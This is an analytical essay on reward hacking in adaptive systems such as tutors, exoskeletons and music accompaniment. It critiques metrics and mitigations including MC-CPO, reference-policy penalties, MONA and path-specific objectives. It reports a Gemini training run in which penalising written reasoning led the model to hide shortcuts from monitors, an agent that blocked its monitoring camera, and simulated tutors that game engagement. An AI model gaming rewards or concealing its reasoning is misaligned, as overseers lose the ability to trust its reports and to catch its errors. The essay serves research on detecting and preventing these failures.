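These outcomes are particularly poor at detecting tasks that are too easy, because a child who never leaves level 1 makes few mistakes, feels calm and has little reason to quit.

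### What would have happened anyway

A randomly assigned control group shows how users would have changed without the learned controller. In the tutoring example, pupils' probe scores stayed at 60%, which suggests that the controller taught them nothing. If pupils randomly assigned to a fixed program improved from 60% to 68%, the controller left its pupils 8 points worse off than the fixed program would have. If the users were instead patients with a progressive disease, and the control group fell to 52%, holding steady at 60% would be a real benefit, although the rise in practice scores from 70% to 85% would still misrepresent it.

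A control group with fixed settings shows whether adapting the settings helps at all, while one whose settings change at random, as in Xu and Zhang's trial, shows whether the learned policy times its changes better than chance. A cautious study would include both, since each tests only one of these.

A control group, as in Poggensee and Collins's exoskeleton study, separates the controller's effect from that of users' own practice. It also guards against lucky readings if the trial collects new data after the search has ended. But random assignment makes the groups alike without improving the measure, so a controller that sets easy tasks will still look better in a trial that compares scores from practice sessions.

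### Running the conditions in reverse

When a setting's effect disappears soon after the setting changes, each participant can serve as their own control. But people change during the experiment, which complicates the comparison. Martin and Collins point out that even the best setting may shift as an exoskeleton wearer goes from novice to expert.

If everyone walks with setting A and then with setting B, B benefits from the practice. The order A, B, B, A removes this bias if practice adds the same amount from each walk to the next. Suppose practice alone adds 0, 2, 4 and 6 points to the energy saving on the four walks. A gains an average of 3 points from its first and last walks, and B gains an average of 3 from the two in between. If most of the improvement comes early, and practice adds 0, 4, 6 and 7 points instead, A gains 3.5 and B gains 5, so B looks 1.5 points too good. Having half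 the participants use the order B, A, A, B would cancel this bias on average.

A search for the best setting seldom includes a test for drift. Martin and Collins designed their search never to measure the same setting twice, because returning to a setting means waiting for the wearer's breathing to settle again. This makes the search faster, but any test for drift has to be done afterwards, in separate walks.

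Reversing the order of the controllers exposes drift and practice effects, and the second measurement makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky reading. This method does not help when a sensor misreads strong assistance every time. It is also of little use for teaching, because a pupil who has learned fractions with one tutor still knows them when the other takes over.

### An index of severity

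Designers might prefer one number to a set of experiments. Olukola and Rahimi propose the Reward Hacking Severity Index, which combines how well a tutor scored with how often it broke a set of teaching rules:

index = (return / best return) × size of violations

The return is the total reward a tutor earned, and the best return is the highest among the tutors in the comparison. The size of violations is

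√((p² + d² + e²) / 3)

where p is the share of ten-step stretches in which the student made too little progress, and d is the share in which the work demanded too little thought. The third quantity, e, is the share of steps at which accumulated engagement exceeded accumulated mastery by more than 20%, after rescaling to make the two comparable.

For the simulated tutor rewarded for engagement, the three shares were 0.538, 0.708 and 0.677, which combine to 0.645. This tutor also had the best return, so its index is 1.000 × 0.645 = 0.645. The tutor with a mixed reward and limits on its choices has an index of 0.433 × 0.237 = 0.10.

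| Tutor | Share of best return | Size of violations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement reward | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.65 |
| Mixed reward | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.32 |
| Mastery reward | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.10 |
| Mixed reward with limits | 0.433 | 0.237 | 0.10 |

The mixed-reward tutor broke the rules almost as much as the engagement tutor, but its index is half as large because it earned less reward. Olukola and Rahimi intended this, since they define reward hacking as requiring a high score as well as violations. A tutor that teaches badly and scores badly doesn't qualify. That is a reasonable use of the term, but the tutor's low score doesn't help a student who learns nothing. Adding a fifth tutor with twice the current best return would also halve the index of the other four, even if they taught exactly as before.

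The returns do not seem to be on the same scale. The mastery tutor's students gained about 0.0177 on each of 27 concepts, and its reward multiplied gains by 100, for a total of about 48, close to its reported return of 47.52. The index therefore appears to divide points for mastery by the engagement tutor's points for engagement. Doubling the mastery reward would raise the mastery tutor's index from 0.10 to 0.21 without changing the best policy.

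The violations depend on rules and thresholds that Olukola and Rahimi chose. One rule sets a minimum average of 0.4 for how much thought the work demands. The software enforced this minimum on the tutor with limits, and meeting it then improved that tutor's score on the index. Without this rule in the index, the tutor with limits would score 0.12 and the mastery tutor 0.09, which reverses their order. Both scores would still be far below the engagement tutor's 0.61. Olukola and Rahimi's own sensitivity analysis also ranks the mastery tutor ahead of the tutor with limits when the minimum is 0.45 or higher.

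A tutor can also satisfy the rules while teaching poorly. A detailed explanation scores exactly 0.4 on the demand scale, so a tutor that gave only detailed explanations would meet the minimum without asking the student to attempt anything. It might also avoid the other violations, because explanations raise mastery in the simulation.

Olukola and Rahimi say the index lies between 0 and 1, but they report a mean of 0.737 and a standard deviation of 0.615 for single sessions of the engagement tutor. Values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.44, so some sessions must have exceeded 1. This is probably because the best return is an average, which a single session can beat. The index works for rough comparisons within one experiment, preferably with its two factors shown separately, but treating any particular value as safe would be risky.

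### Right answers without recorded progress

The index comes from simulated students. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, looked for the same problem in the records of two real platforms. They counted correct answers that did not raise the student's recorded mastery. These made up 26.5% of interactions on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, and 3.1% in XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform. They interpret both rates as confirming that reward hacking is visible in deployed systems.

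The samples are smaller than the abstract suggests. It gives the rates alongside totals of 16.2 million interactions for Junyi and 14,453 students for XES3G5M, but the rates are based on 90,485 out of 340,988 for Junyi and 6,269 out of 199,605 for XES3G5M. Those samples are still large, and the definition of mastery is a bigger problem.

In the Chinese data, mastery is an estimate that Olukola and Rahimi computed from the answers themselves, using a running average that gives each new answer a weight of 0.08:

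new estimate = 0.92 × old estimate + 0.08 × answer

The rule counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For example, a right answer moves a student's estimate from 0.5 to 0.54. Every right answer raises the estimate until it reaches its maximum, so a right answer without a gain can hardly occur, and the 3.1% mostly reflects the formula.

On Junyi, mastery rises when the platform upgrades the student. If a platform upgraded students after five right answers in a row, a student who got all five right would give four correct answers without a gain in mastery, a rate of 80%, even while learning well. The two definitions of mastery are the simpler explanation for the difference between the platforms. Olukola and Rahimi attribute it to the students, who answered 65% of questions correctly on Junyi and 83% on the Chinese platform, but more right answers would, if anything, create more chances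 for a right answer without a gain.

Even with a perfect measure of mastery, a single interaction without a gain is not gaming. People practise what they already know in order to keep it, as in the 1929 experiment with word lists. Detecting gaming would require a comparison over time. If the rate of such interactions were 26.5% under a reference policy and rose to 40% as a controller was trained on correct answers, while probe scores stayed flat, that would be good reason to suspect the controller. Olukola and Rahimi make no such comparison on either platform.

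### Training on the detector

A designer who has found an empty gain will be tempted to put the detector into the reward. In the tutoring example, practice success ended 25 points above probe success, and deducting that gap seems a natural penalty. But

practice success − (practice success − probe success) = probe success

so the controller now has a reward of 60 instead of 85 and will earn more only by raising success on probes. Teaching would do that, and so would drilling the pupils on questions that resemble the probes, as the contractors in Texarkana did. The probes would have become another proxy, and the designer would have lost the means of telling the difference.

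Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts to earn reward. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

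A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests the penalty was the cause. This was one small run and not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

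*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that when penalties come from an imperfect monitor, optimization can favor violations that the monitor misses. An exoskeleton or a tutor has no written reasoning to disguise, but the sensors and probes its designers use are also imperfect monitors.

Keeping the detector out of the reward does not fully solve the problem, because people also choose which version to ship. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a tutor, half of which game their measure. A check that catches 40 of the 50 gaming versions and wrongly rejects none of the others leaves 60 versions, ten of them gaming. If the company ships the version with the highest practice score, and gaming produces the highest scores, it will ship one of those ten. Ranking the 60 by a delayed test would be safer, but the company would then need another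 test, not used for choosing, to measure how much its pupils had learned.

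## Limiting what the controller may do

A delayed test can show that a measured gain was not a real improvement, but only after the controller has learned to produce it. By then, some people have had weeks of poor practice. Designers can try to prevent this by changing the reward or by restricting the controller's choices. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer similarly restricts what staff may do when their most important work is hard to measure.

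### Putting a price on harm

The simplest change is to subtract points for a harm that the designer can measure:

reward = engagement − w × harm

The fixed weight w sets how much the controller must gain on the proxy to offset each unit of harm. Olukola and Rahimi used a one-step test in which a tutor chooses between two actions. The gaming action earns 1 point for engagement but does 1 unit of harm, while the teaching action earns 0.6 and does none. At a weight of 0.3, the gaming action scores 0.7, so the tutor chooses it. Any weight above 0.4 makes teaching the better choice. But if a redesign made the gaming action more engaging, so that it earned 3 points, the weight would have to exceed 2.4. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the proxy can outweigh any amount of harm. The mixed-reward tutor that gave so much encouragement had made this kind of trade.

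He and colleagues heavily penalized the worst mistakes of their ward-round tutor. If a judge model found a factual error, unsafe advice or a broken format, the whole response scored −15, however good the rest of it was. They report that this veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and fewer than 2% later. In 300 further simulated cases, they gave one student a mistaken belief, and the trained tutor got the student to correct it in the next turn 88.5% of the time.

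The veto stops a friendly tone from making up for a dangerous omission in the same response, but the controller can still accept occasional vetoes in exchange for higher scores on other responses. Suppose a cautious style always scores 6, while a more agreeable style scores 8 but draws the veto, which scores −15, one time in 20. The agreeable style averages 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 15 = 6.85, so training would favor it. The 2% rate also leaves out any failures the judge missed.

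### Setting a limit instead

In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a budget for each kind of harm, and training looks for the highest reward within those budgets. The Lagrangian method does this by changing the weight during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (harm − budget)

The weight rises while the controller is over budget and falls while it is under, but never goes below zero. Suppose the budget in the one-step test is zero and the step size is 0.1. A tutor that always chooses the gaming action adds 0.1 to the weight at each update. After five updates, that action is worth 0.5, so teaching is the better choice. If gaming earned 3 points instead of 1, the weight would keep rising until it passed 2.4, and the designer would not need to adjust it.

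The budget usually applies to an average, which can hide harm to a minority. If 90 pupils waste no exercises and ten waste 50 each, the average is five per pupil. A controller that can tell pupils apart may produce such a split if that raises its measured performance. To protect every pupil, the designer needs a budget for each one.

Designers can also make a limit absolute by removing an action from the controller's options. In their simulated Python tutor, Olukola and Rahimi blocked any topic whose prerequisites the student had not mastered. The severity index fell from 0.317 with the mixed reward alone to 0.102 with both this rule and the floor on how much thought the work demanded. The amount of thought demanded is also part of the index.

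Removing the prerequisite rule raised the index to 0.240, and removing the floor raised it to 0.264. Without the floor, some tutors hardly varied what they did. One gave a simple explanation in 137 of its 150 steps, and another gave encouragement in 133. Without the prerequisite rule, the tutor fell below the floor in 60% of ten-step stretches even though the software was supposed to enforce it, so the floor was evidently not a hard limit on its own.

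### A tutor that unlocks topics

MC-CPO, short for mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation, combines two kinds of limit. The tutor may offer a topic only when the pupil's estimated mastery of every prerequisite has reached a threshold (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the larger simulations). The software gives every other topic a probability of zero, however much reward it would bring. MC-CPO also uses Lagrangian weights to keep slow progress, undemanding work and engagement without learning within set limits.

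In the one-step test, Olukola and Rahimi found that a tutor trained without limits chose the gaming action 99.9% of the time, and one trained with MC-CPO chose it 0.04% of the time. They then tried a chain of five concepts, each unlocking the next. At each of five steps, the tutor could teach a concept or choose a gaming action. Teaching a concept earned 0.6 and succeeded 80% of the time if the concept was new, while a gaming action earned 1 and taught nothing. They also tested a filter that blocked the gaming action only after training. The last column of the table is calculated from their published costs.

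| Tutor | Gaming action chosen | Total reward | Steps on which the pupil learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 93% | 4.77 | 0.26 |
| Filter added after training | 0% | 2.94 | 1.27 |
| MC-CPO | 30% | 3.54 | 2.31 |

MC-CPO earned more than the filter, and Olukola and Rahimi count this in its favor. But the whole difference came from gaming. Later steps count slightly less, so the five steps add up to 4.90, and the total reward is

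4.90 × (0.6 + 0.4 × share of gaming)

This formula reproduces all three totals. The filtered tutor's 2.94 is the most that any tutor can earn without gaming.

The learning figures are better evidence for MC-CPO. The filtered tutor spent most of its steps on teaching that added nothing, probably by repeating concepts the pupil had already mastered. Its training rewarded only engagement, and blocking bad actions does not necessarily make the remaining ones good. Still, a tutor that taught a new concept at every step would have reached about 3.9.

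MC-CPO kept gaming in the chain because the gaming action was always available and only the costs discouraged it. Olukola and Rahimi generally set each budget as a fraction of the unconstrained tutor's cost, which would leave room for some gaming. How often the tutor gamed also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

Olukola and Rahimi also prove that filtering can do worse than training within the limits. In their example, a tutor can take a gaming action worth 1 point, an idle action worth 0, or a preparatory action that earns nothing immediately but leads to a lesson worth R, which is less than 1. A tutor trained without limits learns to take the gaming action. When the filter blocks that action, the tutor idles and earns 0. A tutor trained within the limits learns to prepare the lesson and earns R.

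The proof works only if the filter cannot switch to a useful action that the trained policy never chose. The theorem's stated condition is looser. Under it, the filter can use any permitted action, including preparation, and the gap disappears. The same assumption affects the one-step test, where the filtered tutor earned almost nothing. That test had only two actions, so a filter that replaced gaming with teaching would have earned 0.6, as much as MC-CPO did. The theorem shows only that a gap can exist, not how common it is.

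Further tests used simulated students based on records from Junyi Academy and XES3G5M. Olukola and Rahimi report that MC-CPO raised mastery gains by 18.3% on Junyi and 54.0% on XES3G5M. Under their stated rule, a tutor passed if each of its costs was at least 1% lower than the unconstrained tutor's. MC-CPO passed in none of ten runs on Junyi and two of ten on XES3G5M. The XES3G5M records may also have had no influence on the test, because the unconstrained tutor's results match those from an earlier simulation without student records in every digit the two tables share.

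### The gate is also a proxy

The prerequisite rule depends on estimated mastery, and the tutor's choices affect the estimate. With Olukola and Rahimi's running average for XES3G5M, a pupil who starts at 0.5 passes the threshold of 0.7 after seven right answers in a row, whether the questions were hard or trivial. If later topics are more engaging, the controller can get more reward by asking seven easy questions to unlock them.

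Using hints to keep every pupil's success rate near 75% would have the same effect, but more slowly. The estimate drifts towards the pupil's success rate, so the tutor would eventually open every topic to everyone.

Olukola and Rahimi tested how errors in the estimate affect MC-CPO by adding random noise to the estimate after training. Reward fell by less than 0.4%, and the tutor stayed within its budgets. But random noise is as likely to close the gate as to open it, whereas easy questions always push the estimate up. An estimate that is too low is also a problem, because it confines a pupil to old material. Olukola and Rahimi raise a related concern about fairness, since slower learners would have fewer topics to choose from for longer.

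Limits on the controller's own settings avoid this problem, because the software has an exact record of them. When the exoskeleton researchers lowered the maximum ankle torque, the new limit did not depend on an estimate of the wearer's comfort. A minimum time limit in a quiz would work the same way.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer who cannot list every bad action may still have a policy that works acceptably, such as a teacher's usual practice. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking compares a learned policy with a reference policy, also use the reference policy in training. Their controller maximises

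proxy total − λ × distance from the reference policy

λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and r is the proxy's correlation with the goal. A weaker correlation gives a larger λ and keeps the controller closer to the reference policy. The distance depends on how often each policy produces each combination of situation and action, and grows quickly when the controller does things that are rare under the reference policy.

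In the hints example, the standard deviation of 2.1 and correlation of 0.53 give the penalty a λ of about 1.78. If the controller chooses only how often to give hints, the distance is the change in that rate from the teacher's 10%, divided by 0.3.

| Share of sets with hints | Change in correct answers | Penalty | Points on later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% (teacher) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
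| 20% | +0.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 100% | +2.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Every change loses the controller more than it gains, so it leaves hints at 10%. This protects the pupil from constant hints, but it also rules out giving no hints, which would have raised the later test score slightly, by 0.2 points.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy's gain on the proxy exceeds the penalty, the policy also does better than the reference policy on the goal. The guarantee covers only policies limited to what the reference policy sometimes does, and it depends on using the true value of r. To find r, a designer has to measure the goal, at least for a sample of users. If the designer in the hints example guessed that r was 0.95, λ would fall to about 0.66 and the penalty for constant hints to about 2.0. The controller would then give hints on every set.

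The simulated insulin controller shows why the distance from the reference policy should include situations as well as actions. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts almost the same as the reference policy, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. In the table, higher scores (closer to zero) mean better health.

| Training method | Health score |
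|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −599,000 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on different actions | −74,800 |
| Reference policy | −72,600 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on different situations and actions | −47,600 |
| True goal | −43,400 |

Penalising the controller for acting differently from the reference policy prevented the disaster, but the controller did no better than that policy. When the penalty also covered differences in the situations the controller reached, it achieved about 86% of the improvement possible from training on the true goal. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true score, which a designer could not do without measuring the true goal.

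### Shorter horizons

Lowering a baseline takes planning, because the controller has to make the user do badly now to show a larger improvement later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) describes a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. The controller learns only from the reward for its current action, as if γ were zero. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, adds to that reward based on how useful the action is likely to be later, and has to judge this without seeing the outcome.

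For the user who scores 10 under a normal time limit and 6 under a tight one, a controller that starts with the tight limit can gain 4 points by relaxing it later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits those points to the tight start. Under MONA, neither start earns any immediate reward. A teacher who sees no use in the tight limit gives it less approval, so the controller learns to start with the normal one.

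In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests it never saw. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to prevent an agent in a simple simulation from blocking the camera that monitored it. None of their experiments involved an adaptive system with human users.

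MONA does not address gaming that raises the score immediately, such as telling a pupil the answer. Only a low mark from the overseer would discourage that. Approval is also a proxy, and the controller may learn to make useless actions look promising to the overseer.

MONA also limits what a tutor can discover. Spreading out practice lowers scores at first but improves memory weeks later, so the tutor would learn to do it only if the overseer already valued it. Basing approval on pupils' later results could teach the tutor to space practice, but it could also bring back gaming over several steps, which Farquhar and colleagues found can happen when approval depends on outcomes. They accept that the controller will miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, whose risks they considered limited.

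### Leaving out one route

A controller can also plan ahead without being rewarded for changing the user's mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training method in which the designer marks part of a situation as "delicate", meaning that its ideal state is hard to define and it is easy to manipulate. The paper's main example is a person's preferences. Training then calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, such as doing nothing.

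Suppose the user of a walking app hopes to walk 8,000 steps a day and would rate a 500-step target 2 out of 5. If the app persuades the user that 500 steps is a good day, the rating rises to 5, and an ordinary controller is rewarded for the 3 extra points. A path-specific objective instead uses the rating the user would have given without the persuasion, which is still 2, so the controller gains nothing by persuading the user.

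The app may still change the user's expectations by accident. A run of easy targets could lower them even if the controller gained nothing from the change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm. They call proving stability an open challenge.

The calculation also needs the rating the user would have given without hearing the message, which nobody can observe because the user has already heard it. Designers can use experiments to estimate this rating for effects one step ahead, but generally not for effects further ahead. For those, they would have to rely on a model of the user, which may be wrong in ways the controller can exploit.

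In therapy, the influence that designers rule out may be part of the treatment. If they mark a stroke patient's confidence as delicate, the program gets no reward for restoring it, even when the patient needs confidence to keep practising. Leaving it unmarked means the program can raise its ratings by making the patient overconfident.

### A second judge

Some gaming is easy to recognise because the results look unnatural. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hears a musician's melody and supplies chords in real time. Its reward came mainly from models that scored how well the chords fitted the melody. The system learned to repeat a few safe chords, which fitted well but made dull music.

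Wu and colleagues added a judge, a model that learns to tell the system's chord sequences from those in a collection of songs. The system earns an extra reward of

−ln(1 − p)

where p is the judge's estimate of the probability that the chords came from the collection. Repetitive sequences are easy to spot and earn little. The judge keeps learning during training, so a trick that fools it at one stage may fail later. After an opening phase, it learns only while the average extra reward is above 1, which corresponds to a p of roughly 63%. Otherwise, the judge could become so accurate that the system had no useful signal to learn from.

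Twelve experienced musicians played with this system, an earlier one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained only to imitate songs. The new system had the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the musician's sense of control. Its lead over the earlier system was significant for speed and control. One musician complained that the earlier system kept giving "the same two chords". That system's reward already included a penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, but alternating between two chords would never trigger it. The musician was encountering the results of gaming that the system had learned while training on recorded melodies.

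The ratings do not isolate the judge's effect, because the new system had also trained on more songs and with an extra reward for variety. Wu and colleagues tested a version without the judge only in simulation, where its chords fitted the melody well but varied less.

A model trained on records of good teachers could score an automated tutor. The model would probably detect a tutor that gave endless encouragement, but it would also give a lower score to a better method that no teacher had used. A tutor could also learn to copy a good teacher's pattern of questions without helping pupils learn.

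### Controls for the user

Users can often report a problem that no sensor detects. Janwani and colleagues found a sharp conflict between comfort and energy use in one of their three exoskeleton wearers. This person was most comfortable with the device switched off, but used the least energy when one of the two hip assistance settings was close to its maximum. An optimiser that measured only energy would have chosen the near-maximum setting. For each wearer, the method reduced three settings to roughly a single line from comfort to efficiency, which could be adjusted with a slider. Janwani and colleagues suggest this kind of tuning for future work but have not tested it.

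The user's choice may change with experience. Two wearers who were new to the device preferred weak assistance, while the one with experience found strong assistance comfortable and efficient. With only three people, the difference could be individual taste. But if practice does change what feels comfortable, a limit that new users set in the first hour could later keep them from getting help they would welcome, so the system should prompt them to choose again.

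An override lets users reject settings they dislike, but learners often prefer practice that feels easy, so they may keep settings that teach them little.

A cap on stress requires a measure of stress, which the controller can also influence. In the asteroid game, the reading is how far a player's grip is above its recent average, in standard deviations. Suppose the average is 20 newtons, the standard deviation is 4, and a cap stops the game from getting harder once the reading reaches 0.5, or 22 newtons. A controller that held the player just below the cap would gradually pull the average up towards 22. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the cap would then rise towards 24. The player would be under growing strain without ever exceeding the limit. A fixed cap of 22 newtons would not drift, but it would suit some players better than others.

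Telling users how a system adapts helps them both object to it and exploit it. A message such as "this level is slower than the last one" tells players that a better score may not mean greater skill, without revealing exactly what triggered the change.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so it could apply to a tactic that a controller learned without anyone intending it. But a tutoring system that wastes pupils' time with easy exercises probably would not cause enough harm to be banned.

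The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The dancing game that reads a player's mood from the face and pulse could therefore be legal at home but illegal in a school's sports lessons. Stress is harder to classify, because the Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. A school might therefore not be allowed to measure pupils' stress, even in order to limit it.
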